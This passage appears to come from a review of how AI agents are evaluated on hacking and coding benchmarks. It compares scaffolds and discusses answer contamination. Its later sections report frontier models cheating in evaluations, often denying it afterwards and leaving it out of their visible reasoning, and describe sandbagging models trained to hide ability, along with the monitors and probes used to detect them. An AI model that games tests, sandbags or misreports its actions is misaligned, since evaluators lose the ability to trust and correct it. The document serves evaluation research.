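Claude gained 5.5 points more from D-CIPHER than GPT-4 Turbo did, but this difference could be due to chance. If the runs are treated as independent samples, its standard error is about 4.4 points, and two models that benefit equally would differ by 5.5 points or more about one time in five. The evidence that D-CIPHER helps on average is stronger, since the average gain of 3.7 points is about twice its standard error. However, the paper gives no costs for the baseline, so the budgets may not have been equal.

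The benefit also depends on the tasks. GPT-4o gained nothing from D-CIPHER on the two smaller benchmarks, solving 5 of 40 Cybench tasks and 8 of 50 HackTheBox tasks with either scaffold. Claude solved three more tasks on each benchmark with D-CIPHER.

### A weaker model as the Executor

In a system with several agents, evaluators can also vary the model in each role. Udeshi and colleagues kept the stronger model as Auto-prompter and Planner and used a weaker one from the same company as Executor. The table gives the number of tasks solved on NYU CTF Bench.

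| Planner | Weaker Executor | Same model in every role | With weaker Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 38 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 21 | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | 13 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 5 | 6 |

Claude's solve rate fell from 19.0 to 13.0 percent, matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's baseline score. The first three pairs together solved 50 tasks, the same number their three stronger models solved in the baseline. For these models, weakening the Executor erased D-CIPHER's gain over the baseline.

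This suggests that a good plan is of limited use to a model that cannot carry it out. Palisade's ablation on InterCode-CTF also supports this, where the agent solved two fewer tasks with a weaker planner but ten fewer with a weaker model for the thoughts and actions. On real tasks, much of the difficulty is in writing a working script and understanding why a script failed, which the Executor does in D-CIPHER.

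The researchers conclude that D-CIPHER works best when the paired models have similar abilities. Their experiment cannot show this because it did not test two of the four combinations, a weak Planner with a strong Executor and the weak model in every role. Haiku, the weak model, solved 26 tasks as Executor with a strong Planner. If it also solved 26 when filling every role, the strong Planner would be adding nothing. If it solved only 15, the strong Planner would be adding a lot, and an unequal pair could be a good way to save money.

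The two Llama models' scores of zero may have little to do with their hacking ability. Both sometimes wrote tool calls in the wrong syntax, so the software treated the calls as ordinary text and didn't run them. Gemini 1.5 Flash called tools that did not exist, which crashed the run. A scaffold that accepted plain shell commands might have avoided many of these failures.

### Seven models in one scaffold

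In their follow-up to D-CIPHER, Shao and colleagues kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model in every role, testing each model on CTFTiny, a set of 50 tasks from NYU CTF Bench. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 tasks (76 percent), Gemini 2.5 Flash 32, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24, GPT-4.1 20, Qwen 3 14, DeepSeek V3 11 and Llama 4 Maverick 4 (8 percent).

A gap of 68 points is far too large to be luck, so the choice of model matters a great deal within D-CIPHER. But with only one scaffold, the experiment cannot show whether the ranking would hold in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash surprisingly solved eight more tasks than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the study's judging model rated Pro's approach higher on average. Flash may be better suited to this scaffold, or it may have been lucky, since each model had only one run and the eight-task gap is about 1.6 times its unpaired standard error.

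CTFTiny scores can't be compared with scores on the full benchmark, because Shao and colleagues left out tasks that were trivial or prohibitively difficult. They chose the tasks by counting how many of 12 earlier configurations had solved each one. Of the 50 tasks, 29 had been solved by at least four of those configurations. On the full benchmark, the best D-CIPHER configuration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only 44 of 200 tasks.

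The two percentages can differ widely for the same ability. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 tasks, or 76 percent of CTFTiny. From that result alone, its score on the full NYU CTF Bench could be anywhere from 19 percent, if it solved none of the other 150 tasks, to 94 percent, if it solved all of them. The low end equals Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in the original experiments.

The selection also makes CTFTiny a poor test of other scaffolds. The 12 configurations were all versions of D-CIPHER or of CRAKEN, a related system from the same research group. A task that neither system could solve would count as hard, and the researchers may have excluded it even if it suited a very different agent.

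### Five security scaffolds with one model

The opposite experiment keeps the model fixed and changes the scaffold. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* does this with five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. Alias Robotics, the vendor of CAI, ran the study using its own model, alias2-mini. Each scaffold had one run per task, with the same time limits.

| Scaffold | Solved, of 33 | Reported total cost |
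|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI, a small scaffold derived from CAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |

CAI came last in this comparison, even though its vendor had an interest in the outcome. The general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI solved more than twice as many tasks as CAI, which the vendor had built for security work.

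The difference between first and last place is probably not luck. In the task-by-task results in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Claude Code solved nine tasks that CAI missed, and CAI solved one that Claude Code missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 50.

However, the scaffolds had unequal budgets. CAI stopped after 100 turns or $10, while Claude Code's runs cost about $155 on average, so CAI's low score may partly reflect its limits. The reported costs are also unreliable, because 33 runs capped at $10 each could not have cost more than $330, but the table lists $727. GCAI had a different advantage, because a language model had repeatedly rewritten its code, keeping each version that scored higher on a set of Cybench tasks. It may therefore fit that benchmark unusually well.

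The company also ran four of the scaffolds on each task at the same time. They solved 17 tasks when they worked separately and 19 when they could leave notes for one another in a shared file. The company presents this as evidence that communication helps, but CAI solved three of the five tasks listed as gains without ever reading or writing a note, so those three successes can't have come from the notes. With only one run of each setup, a difference of two tasks could also easily be luck.

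The study used only one model, so it cannot measure how the effect of a scaffold depends on the model. Claude Code might not rank first with another model, and the company notes that a stronger model might reduce the differences between scaffolds.

### A full crossed design with 2026 models

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Cybench, tested every combination of three models and three harnesses, though for coding instead of hacking. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix a fault in a real software project so that hidden tests pass. They ran each combination twice, with at most 50 steps per task.

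The minimal harness did not retry failed tool calls, compress the agent's history or check its work. The improved harness retried failed calls, compressed the history and retrieved the relevant parts of it. The full harness also detected repeated actions, had the agent check every step and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
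| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised the score by 10 points on average. Within any one harness, the best and worst models differed by at most 5 points. None of the added features contains task-specific knowledge, so most of the gain comes from eliciting ability the models already had.

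Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. They argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. Their result supports this, but it depends heavily on which models and harnesses they compared. The three models were close together on a coding leaderboard, and one of the harnesses lacked features that most current agents have. They also say that the ratio is not universal.

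The D-CIPHER results show how much the choice of models matters. The equation above can divide the variation in each table of scores into three parts.

| Source of variation | D-CIPHER and its baseline | Three coding harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 79% | 3% |
| Scaffold | 15% | 88% |
| Interaction, including luck | 6% | 9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at hacking than the two GPT-4 models, so most of the variation in the D-CIPHER results came from the choice of model. The three coding models were nearly equal, so little of the variation in their results came from that choice. A claim that scaffolds matter more or less than models is therefore hard to interpret unless it lists the models and scaffolds compared.

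Zhang and colleagues also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of these reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts. If rerunning the experiment typically moved each score by 1.75 points, half the amount expected if attempts were independent, chance alone would produce about as much interaction between model and harness as they found. The data show that the harness clearly affects scores but can't establish which models a given harness suits best.

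A safety evaluation should usually compare models by their best scores rather than their averages across scaffolds, because an attacker will use whichever scaffold works best with the chosen model. GPT-5.4 led in the minimal harness, while GLM-5.1 led in the full one and had the highest score of all. The lead is only two points, so more runs are needed to confirm it.

### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

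*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for the same models in different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, the differences between scaffolds shrank as the models improved. The last column of this table shows the share of the weakest scaffold's failures that the best scaffold avoided.

| Model | Scaffolds | Lowest score | Highest score | Range in points | Failures avoided |
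|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |

The range of scores across scaffolds fell from 20 points to 4, largely because stronger models fail less often, so a scaffold has fewer failures to prevent. The share of failures avoided fell much less, from 30 to 18 percent, and GPT-4o's 20 percent is close to the figure for Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the highest scores for the last three models come from Anthropic's own scaffolds, whose details are not public, and because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wide range partly reflects the larger number of scaffolds it was tested with.

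The same results show that a simple scaffold can score almost as high as a much larger one. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, which has roughly 100 lines of code, scored 76.8 percent. OpenHands, which includes a web browser and editing tools, scored 77.6 percent.

*Cochise* provides similar evidence from hacking. It describes a scaffold of 630 lines, compared with between 1,822 and 9,100 lines for the core code of three other security agents. Its developers used it to run Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 five times each on Game of Active Directory, a practice network of Windows servers divided into three domains (groups of machines under common administration). Every run took over at least one domain, and three of the five runs with each model took over all three. But *Cochise* doesn't compare these results with those of a larger scaffold on the same network, so it can't show how much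 a larger one would have added.

The results on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 are quite different. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 13.6 points, and 14 of the 20 models had a gap of at least 10 points. Newer models did not have clearly smaller gaps. GPT-5's scores ranged from 33.9 to 49.6 percent, while those of the later Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 59.4 to 80.2 percent.

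Better models also raised the score within a single harness, Terminus 2, from 35.2 percent with GPT-5 to 64.7 percent with GPT-5.3-Codex. Scaffolds can therefore matter a lot even when better models produce larger gains.

Two models from this leaderboard have results in the same pair of harnesses, which gives another small crossed design.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Mux | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
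| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 74.6% | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 66.5% | 3.6 |

Mux helped both models, but it seems to have helped GPT-5.3-Codex more. Each score comes from 445 attempts, so it is plausible that Mux's effect depends on the model. This is not certain, because different teams submitted the results and may have used different prompts and settings.

The harnesses also differed in token use. With Claude Opus 4.6, Terminus 2 read a median of 79,400 tokens per attempt and scored 62.9 percent, while Meta-Harness read 755,000 and scored 76.4 percent. Meta-Harness runs also hit the time limit less often, in 7.9 percent of attempts compared with 18.2 percent for Terminus 2. Part of the higher score may come from a larger token budget rather than a better scaffold, and only a comparison with equal budgets could separate the two effects.

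The results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench may differ because the tasks are of different kinds. With Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent nearly matched OpenHands at fixing faults, but with GPT-5 it was the weakest harness on Terminal-Bench. *Cochise* tested mini-SWE-agent on a practice network, where it broke into the first machines but did not get through the later stages of the attack. The paper cautions that this was a pilot with one model, but a long attack plausibly needs more from the scaffold, because the agent has to remember passwords, machines and failed attempts over several hours. This would also fit the large gains in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, where the scaffold managed the agents' notes on long tasks.

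More code does not necessarily make a scaffold better. Stronger models need less help planning and formatting commands, but they still depend on the scaffold to provide tools, maintain memory on long tasks and determine when to stop. An evaluator can reasonably start with a simple scaffold, but should try at least one that works differently before concluding that a strong model cannot complete a long attack.

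## Checking that a solved task shows the ability it is meant to test

An agent can submit the right flag without having the skill the task is meant to test. The model may have remembered the answer from training, found it during the run, or taken a forbidden shortcut. The scaffold may also have supplied the hard part of the solution. The solve rate includes all of these cases, so evaluators need separate checks to detect them.

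### Answers remembered from training

Palisade tested for contamination by telling an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and the agent got nine right. Palisade ran this test partly because of a suspicious case in which an agent used a web address from a different task and returned that task's flag. The agent had very probably remembered the address from its training data.

The test was inconclusive because a correct flag could have come from memory or from a quick solution. The agent had 12 turns per task, so it may have solved the easy ones despite the instruction. Two of the nine are the same task, which appears twice in the benchmark. The tasks on which the agent failed may also be contaminated, since a model that cannot recite a flag may still remember how someone else found it. Without the files and the shell, a correct flag could come only from memory or a guess, but the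 test still wouldn't detect remembered methods. Turtayev and colleagues nevertheless believe the gains from their better agent were genuine.

Another approach is to tell the model not to use what it remembers. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added such an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompt and ran GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, with three attempts at each. The two models had solved a combined 49 of 360 tasks (180 per model), and with the instruction they solved 35. Lee and colleagues attribute much of this 29 percent drop to contamination. The drop is 3.9 percentage points, about 1.6 times the unpaired standard error, so chance could explain some of it. The instruction also can't remove what a model has memorized, and it may have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge.

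A better check is to use tasks that did not exist when the developer trained the model. Lee and colleagues built a system that enters agents in live competitions. All the agents share one team account, but the system tracks each one's progress separately and forwards only the first correct flag for each task, so the agents barely affect the human scoreboard. Three models running in D-CIPHER and EnIGMA had a success rate of 6.3 percent across five competitions in 2025, compared with 14.4 percent on NYU CTF Bench.

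Contamination would explain this gap, but so would harder tasks in the live competitions. Matching tasks by the share of human teams that solved them would help separate the two explanations.

New tasks also don't stay new for long. Competitors publish their solutions, known as write-ups, soon after a contest, and later models may train on them. Private tasks, which evaluators never publish, stay useful for longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, has added private tasks to its own version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. But outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests publishing the records for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest secret.

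### Answers found during the run

An agent can also come across the answer during a test, which CAISI calls solution contamination. This can happen even with tasks written after the model's release. Internet access is a common cause, but evaluators sometimes leak answers too. CAISI once accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could open.

Lee and colleagues measured how much internet access can distort a score. When they gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6 to 24.1 percent. They found 71 cases of what they call cheating in the run logs. The agent copied a flag from a public source in 63 of them and followed a write-up of the task in the other eight.

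If the two percentages are averages over three models and 180 tasks, they correspond to 68 and 130 solved tasks out of 540. The gain is then 62 tasks, and the 71 cases of copied answers could account for all of it, although they may include several runs of the same task. D-CIPHER's original scoring rule credits a flag that appears anywhere in the conversation, so opening a page that contains the flag would count as a solution.

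The survey by He and colleagues misreports these results. They write that Lee and colleagues detected 71 "memorization events" and that removing them lowered the success rate by 29 percent, which a figure caption gives as 29 percentage points. The 71 answers were found online rather than recalled, and the 29 percent is a relative drop from the separate experiment with the changed prompt.

Blocking the internet completely would prevent copying, but it would also stop agents from doing things any security professional does. CAISI saw agents install software, read documentation and consult a public database of factored numbers. In its hacking tests, it now lets agents install software and visit approved websites. Its coding tests run fully offline.

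### Cheating

The AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going beyond its scope to reach a goal by an unintended route. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

None of the prompts encouraged cheating, but all five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs. The counts below are calculated from the percentages, except for GPT-5.4's.

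| Model | Runs with a detected attempt, of 475 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

The three OpenAI models are close enough that chance could explain their order. If the runs are independent, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three times its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the developer's training methods matter more.

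AISI used another language model as a monitor, which read the full record of every run to find these attempts. AISI adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds, but they are lower bounds only if the monitor misses more cases than it wrongly flags.

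When asked whether they had cheated, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning was not enough to catch the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 percent of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

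AISI's monitor counts a run as cheating if the agent tries a forbidden shortcut that fails, whether the agent never finds the flag or goes on to solve the task honestly. GPT-5.4's rate of 14.1 percent can therefore include runs that did not end in a false success. AISI also checks the records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract the cheating rate from the solve rate.

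CAISI's figures show that the rates of attempted and successful cheating can differ. Agents often tried to guess flags on Cybench, but none of these guesses succeeded. Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, report that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3 percent of all Cybench runs and at least 4.8 percent of runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench.

Agents cheated in 4.8 percent of CVE-Bench runs, producing the effect that the scoring program checked for without exploiting the intended flaw. Even this small share can matter, because it is a share of all runs, including failures. If agents appeared to succeed in 20 percent of runs, cheating would account for nearly a quarter of those successes. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks would prevent much of the cheating.

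### How cheating changed a time horizon

Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. This happened when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold, and the estimate depended heavily on how it counted those runs.

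| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has a problem. METR normally counts them as failures, which underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Excluding them left METR with no data on several long tasks, and those tasks have the most influence on a long time horizon.

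METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It relied instead on OpenAI's results from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models.

METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. A new prompt might therefore lower a score by reducing cheating, even if the model's honest performance stays the same or improves. Evaluators who compare scaffolds should check the cheating rate in each.

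### Finding and preventing false successes

CAISI recommends having several language models review the record of each run and having people check the cases they mark as suspicious. The reviewers work better when they have the intended solution, because the flags agents look for turn up in many places and an unusual but honest method can look suspicious. Starting with reviewers that mark too many cases and then refining their instructions also helps, since a missed case is harder to notice than a false alarm.

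Agents also need clear rules. CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up Cybench answers, so it was unclear whether models that did so were breaking a rule. Its rules for CVE-Bench were too strict. They forbade agents to look up any additional information, although a human researcher would normally download and inspect the target's source code. CAISI has since allowed agents to do this, but still forbids them to look up analyses of the flaw or finished attack code.

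When evaluators find a loophole, the best remedy is to close it and run the task again. The new run shows whether the model can solve the task as intended, and evaluators avoid METR's problem of deciding how to count a run that used the loophole.

Broken tasks can also help reveal cheating. AISI accidentally misconfigured one task so that no agent could solve it, and one model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. Evaluators could deliberately include a few impossible tasks in a securely isolated environment. Any correct flag would be a sign of cheating, a leak or contamination.

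### Hints, retrieved documents and specialist tools

An agent can solve a task without cheating and still depend on knowledge that the model lacked. Many agents use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages similar to the current problem and adds them to the prompt. These passages may help the model use knowledge it already had or give it new knowledge.

He and colleagues illustrate the effect of retrieval with an agent called CTFAgent, and a chart in their survey shows retrieval raising GPT-4o's solve rate from 19.5 to 36.5 percent. In the original study, *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model was GPT-4 Turbo, and its solve rate on InterCode-CTF rose from 39 to 73 percent. He and colleagues seem to have divided 39 and 73 solved tasks by 200, the size of NYU CTF Bench,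 although InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks.

The increase from 39 to 73 did not come from retrieval alone, because CTFAgent also had better tools. Ji and colleagues tested each part separately.

| Tasks solved, of 100 | Basic tools | Better tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 39 | 59 |
| With retrieval | 61 | 73 |

Retrieval added 22 solved tasks with the basic tools and 14 with the better ones, where the total rose from 59 to 73. The second increase is more reliable because both agents had the same tools and up to 30 rounds. The first is measured against the original InterCode agent, which solved 39 tasks and none after its fourth round, so its score may be lower for other reasons too. On NYU CTF Bench, retrieval raised the number of solved tasks from 13 to 18 out of 200, which could easily be luck.

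Retrieval seems to have helped GPT-4 Turbo mainly to exploit weaknesses it had found. With the better tools but no retrieval, the model identified the weakness in 76 tasks and solved 59 of them. With retrieval, it identified the weakness in 82 and solved 73, so the number of tasks where it found the weakness but didn't get the flag fell from 17 to 9.

Another experiment by Ji and colleagues suggests that some of this help was only a reminder. They wrote 1,996 multiple-choice questions about hacking techniques, then removed the options to make open versions. GPT-4 Turbo answered 86 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly but only 52 percent of the open ones. Lucky guesses among four options explain only a small part of the difference. In many cases, the model could recognise the right technique but not produce it unaided. Retrieval that supplies such a technique mostly reveals ability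 the model already had.

Evaluators can use the same method to examine a particular success by asking the model about the retrieved fact in a new conversation, without the document. If the model answers correctly, the document was probably a reminder. If it can't even choose the right answer from a list, the document probably added knowledge.

They should also check where the documents come from. Ji and colleagues built their collection from write-ups on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions. Lee and colleagues found that their agent had used write-ups of NYU CTF Bench tasks from the same site. Anyone building such a collection needs to remove write-ups of the test tasks, or retrieval may give the agent the answers.

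Tools can contain knowledge too. Ji and colleagues gave their agent a better decompiler, a program that turns compiled software back into readable code. They also wrote hints for problems that models often had with particular tools. One hint told the agent to look at the decompiled code before starting its analysis. Such advice applies to many tasks, so it would pass METR's test from earlier, but a hint about where the weakness is in one program would not.

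### Real attackers have help too

One reply is that none of this help should count against a score, because real attackers can search the web, read write-ups and buy specialist software. This is a good argument for allowing general help, since a test without ordinary tools will underestimate what an attacker could do with a model. CAISI notes that full internet access may be the most realistic condition for some tasks.

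The argument is weaker for write-ups of the test task itself. An attacker looking for a new flaw in a company's software can't download the solution, because nobody has written one. If an agent solves a test task by copying, its success is weak evidence of how it would do against such a target. But if a flaw is already public, an attacker may well find working attack code online. An agent that finds and adapts such code is a real threat, but the evaluator should report this as skill in using published attacks.

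Measuring the danger is different from measuring the model's contribution to it. If an attacker could have succeeded with the same documents and tools but without the model, the model adds little, however high the agent's score. To measure what the model adds, evaluators would have to compare people who have only the documents and tools with people who also have the model.

### Credit for partial progress

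Pass-or-fail scoring hides near misses and gives a lucky guess the same score as a careful solution. Shao and colleagues created the CTF Competency Index in their follow-up to D-CIPHER to provide more detail.

One language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acted as the judge. For each task, the system summarised a write-up by an expert or the task's author and did the same for the agent's run. The judge then compared the two summaries and scored the agent on six factors:

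- understanding of the vulnerability
- thoroughness in gathering information
- method of exploitation
- technical accuracy
- efficiency
- ability to adapt.

The index is a weighted mean of these scores. If $T$ is the summary of the agent's run, $G$ is the summary of the expert's solution, $F_i$ is the score for factor $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, then

$$\text{CCI}(T,G) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i F_i(T,G), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i = 1$$

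Shao and colleagues weighted the six factors equally, so the index is the average of the six scores. It runs from 0 to 1, though the paper's charts use a scale up to 100.

Unlike a solve rate, the separate factor scores can show where agents go wrong. Successful and failed runs had similar scores for gathering information and understanding the vulnerability, but failed runs scored much lower on exploitation, efficiency and adaptability. In failed runs, the agents often seem to have understood the problem without managing to build a working attack.

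The average is less informative than the six scores. Shao and colleagues weight the factors equally because they consider all six necessary for finding a flag, but in an average, a high score on one factor makes up for a low score on another. An agent with full marks on five factors and zero for exploitation would get 0.83, even though it could not carry out an attack.

Results on PentestEval, a benchmark described by He and colleagues, show how misleading partial scores can be. The benchmark divides a simulated attack into six stages. The average score per stage is 0.41, but fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6 percent of the attacks from start to finish.

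The index also measures how closely an agent follows one expert's solution. Many tasks have several solutions, so an agent may lose marks for finding a different one. In the baseline results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher average index than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Flash solved eight more tasks. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Pro reasons in a more structured way, but Pro's work may merely look more like a write-up. The eight extra solved tasks are stronger evidence than the index of how dangerous the agents are, provided Flash solved them honestly.

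A language model judge may also reward a confident style, miss a small technical error, or give higher marks throughout if it has evidence that the agent found the flag. Giving higher marks for finding the flag would make the index seem to separate success from failure better than it does. The judge may also give higher marks to related models. Claude 4 Sonnet came first in the index with another Claude model as judge, but it also solved the most tasks, so favouritism is not needed to explain its lead.

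Ji and colleagues took some precautions against these problems when they graded the open questions. Their main judge was GPT-4 Turbo, so they had another company's model regrade GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The second judge gave those answers 55 percent, compared with 52 percent from GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4 Turbo had not inflated its own score. They also had people grade the human participants' answers, which tended to be short, because they thought a language model would judge them unfairly.

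Security experts could check the CTF Competency Index in a similar way, by scoring a sample of runs without knowing which model produced them or whether it found the flag. If the experts and the judge often disagreed, differences between models on the index would mean little. Where possible, evaluators should give partial credit for steps that a program can verify, such as those in The Last Ones, and use the judge's scores mainly to find runs that a person should read.

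## Testing for ability that a model does not show

When a model scores badly under every setup evaluators try, they can't check whether they missed one that works, because nobody knows the model's true ability.

To test elicitation methods, researchers build models whose ability they know in advance. These are examples of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property so that researchers can test methods for finding it. The researchers take a model that can do a task and train it to do badly except under a secret condition. They then check how much of the ability an elicitation method brings back.

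### Scoring an elicitation method

In an invented example, a model organism solves 70 percent of tasks when its makers unlock it and 10 percent when they don't. An evaluator who doesn't know how to unlock it gets it to 58 percent. The share of the hidden ability recovered is

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{shown}}}{E_{\text{true}} - E_{\text{shown}}} = \frac{58 - 10}{70 - 10} = 0.8$$

or 80 percent.

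In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the hidden ability in eleven model organisms by changing part of each model's internal activity as it ran. A value above 100 percent is possible because the "true" ability is only a score measured under one setup, which another score can exceed through luck or a better setup.

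$R$ becomes unreliable when the gap between a model's true and shown ability is small. On 100 tasks, chance can easily move a score by 5 points. That changes $R$ by about 8 percentage points if the gap is 60 points, but by 38 if the gap is 13.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

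Under one definition, a model has a capability if it performs well with some prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. This is latent ability when the prompt is the only part of the setup that testers can change.

Their most successful method was supervised fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of good answers. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains so little information. Training on examples from one subject also tended to recover hidden ability in the others.

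The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model as examples, many of them wrong, the locked model often stayed well below its true ability no matter how many it saw. They point out that this result weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

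They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the successful ones. This recovered most of the model's ability to write code and explain mistakes in it, but worked much less well on maths, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer.

In one version, the model made 640 attempts per round and then trained on the best 64. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a round contains fewer than one correct answer on average, so nearly all of the 64 training examples are wrong.

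These models were small by current standards, and the lock was added in the last step of training. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock in from the start of training in a toy experiment, unlocking the model took two to four times as much data.

### An audit with hidden sandbaggers

In these experiments, the researchers knew that every model had hidden abilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this harder situation with two teams from the AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

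Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task. Oak held back only on InterCode-CTF, the high-school hacking benchmark, and its password was a small detail in how the prompt formatted its list of tools. The other three models were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

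In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
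|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Benign | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Benign | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90 percent for a sandbagger and at most 50 percent for a benign model.

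Transcripts can be misleading. Yew was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing, and the blue team had the unpadded original as a trusted reference. The blue team expected a more capable model and became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Yang and colleagues had seen GPT-4 do the same in 2023 and taken it as a sign that the model lacked ability.

Prompting didn't reliably identify sandbaggers either. The blue team tried many prompts, including Bible verses, reasoning that a large improvement would reveal a sandbagger. Oak improved by 8 points on InterCode-CTF with one prompt, but benign models often improved as much, and Cedar improved less than some benign models. The probes flagged Cedar, but the double negatives caused false alarms in other models, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

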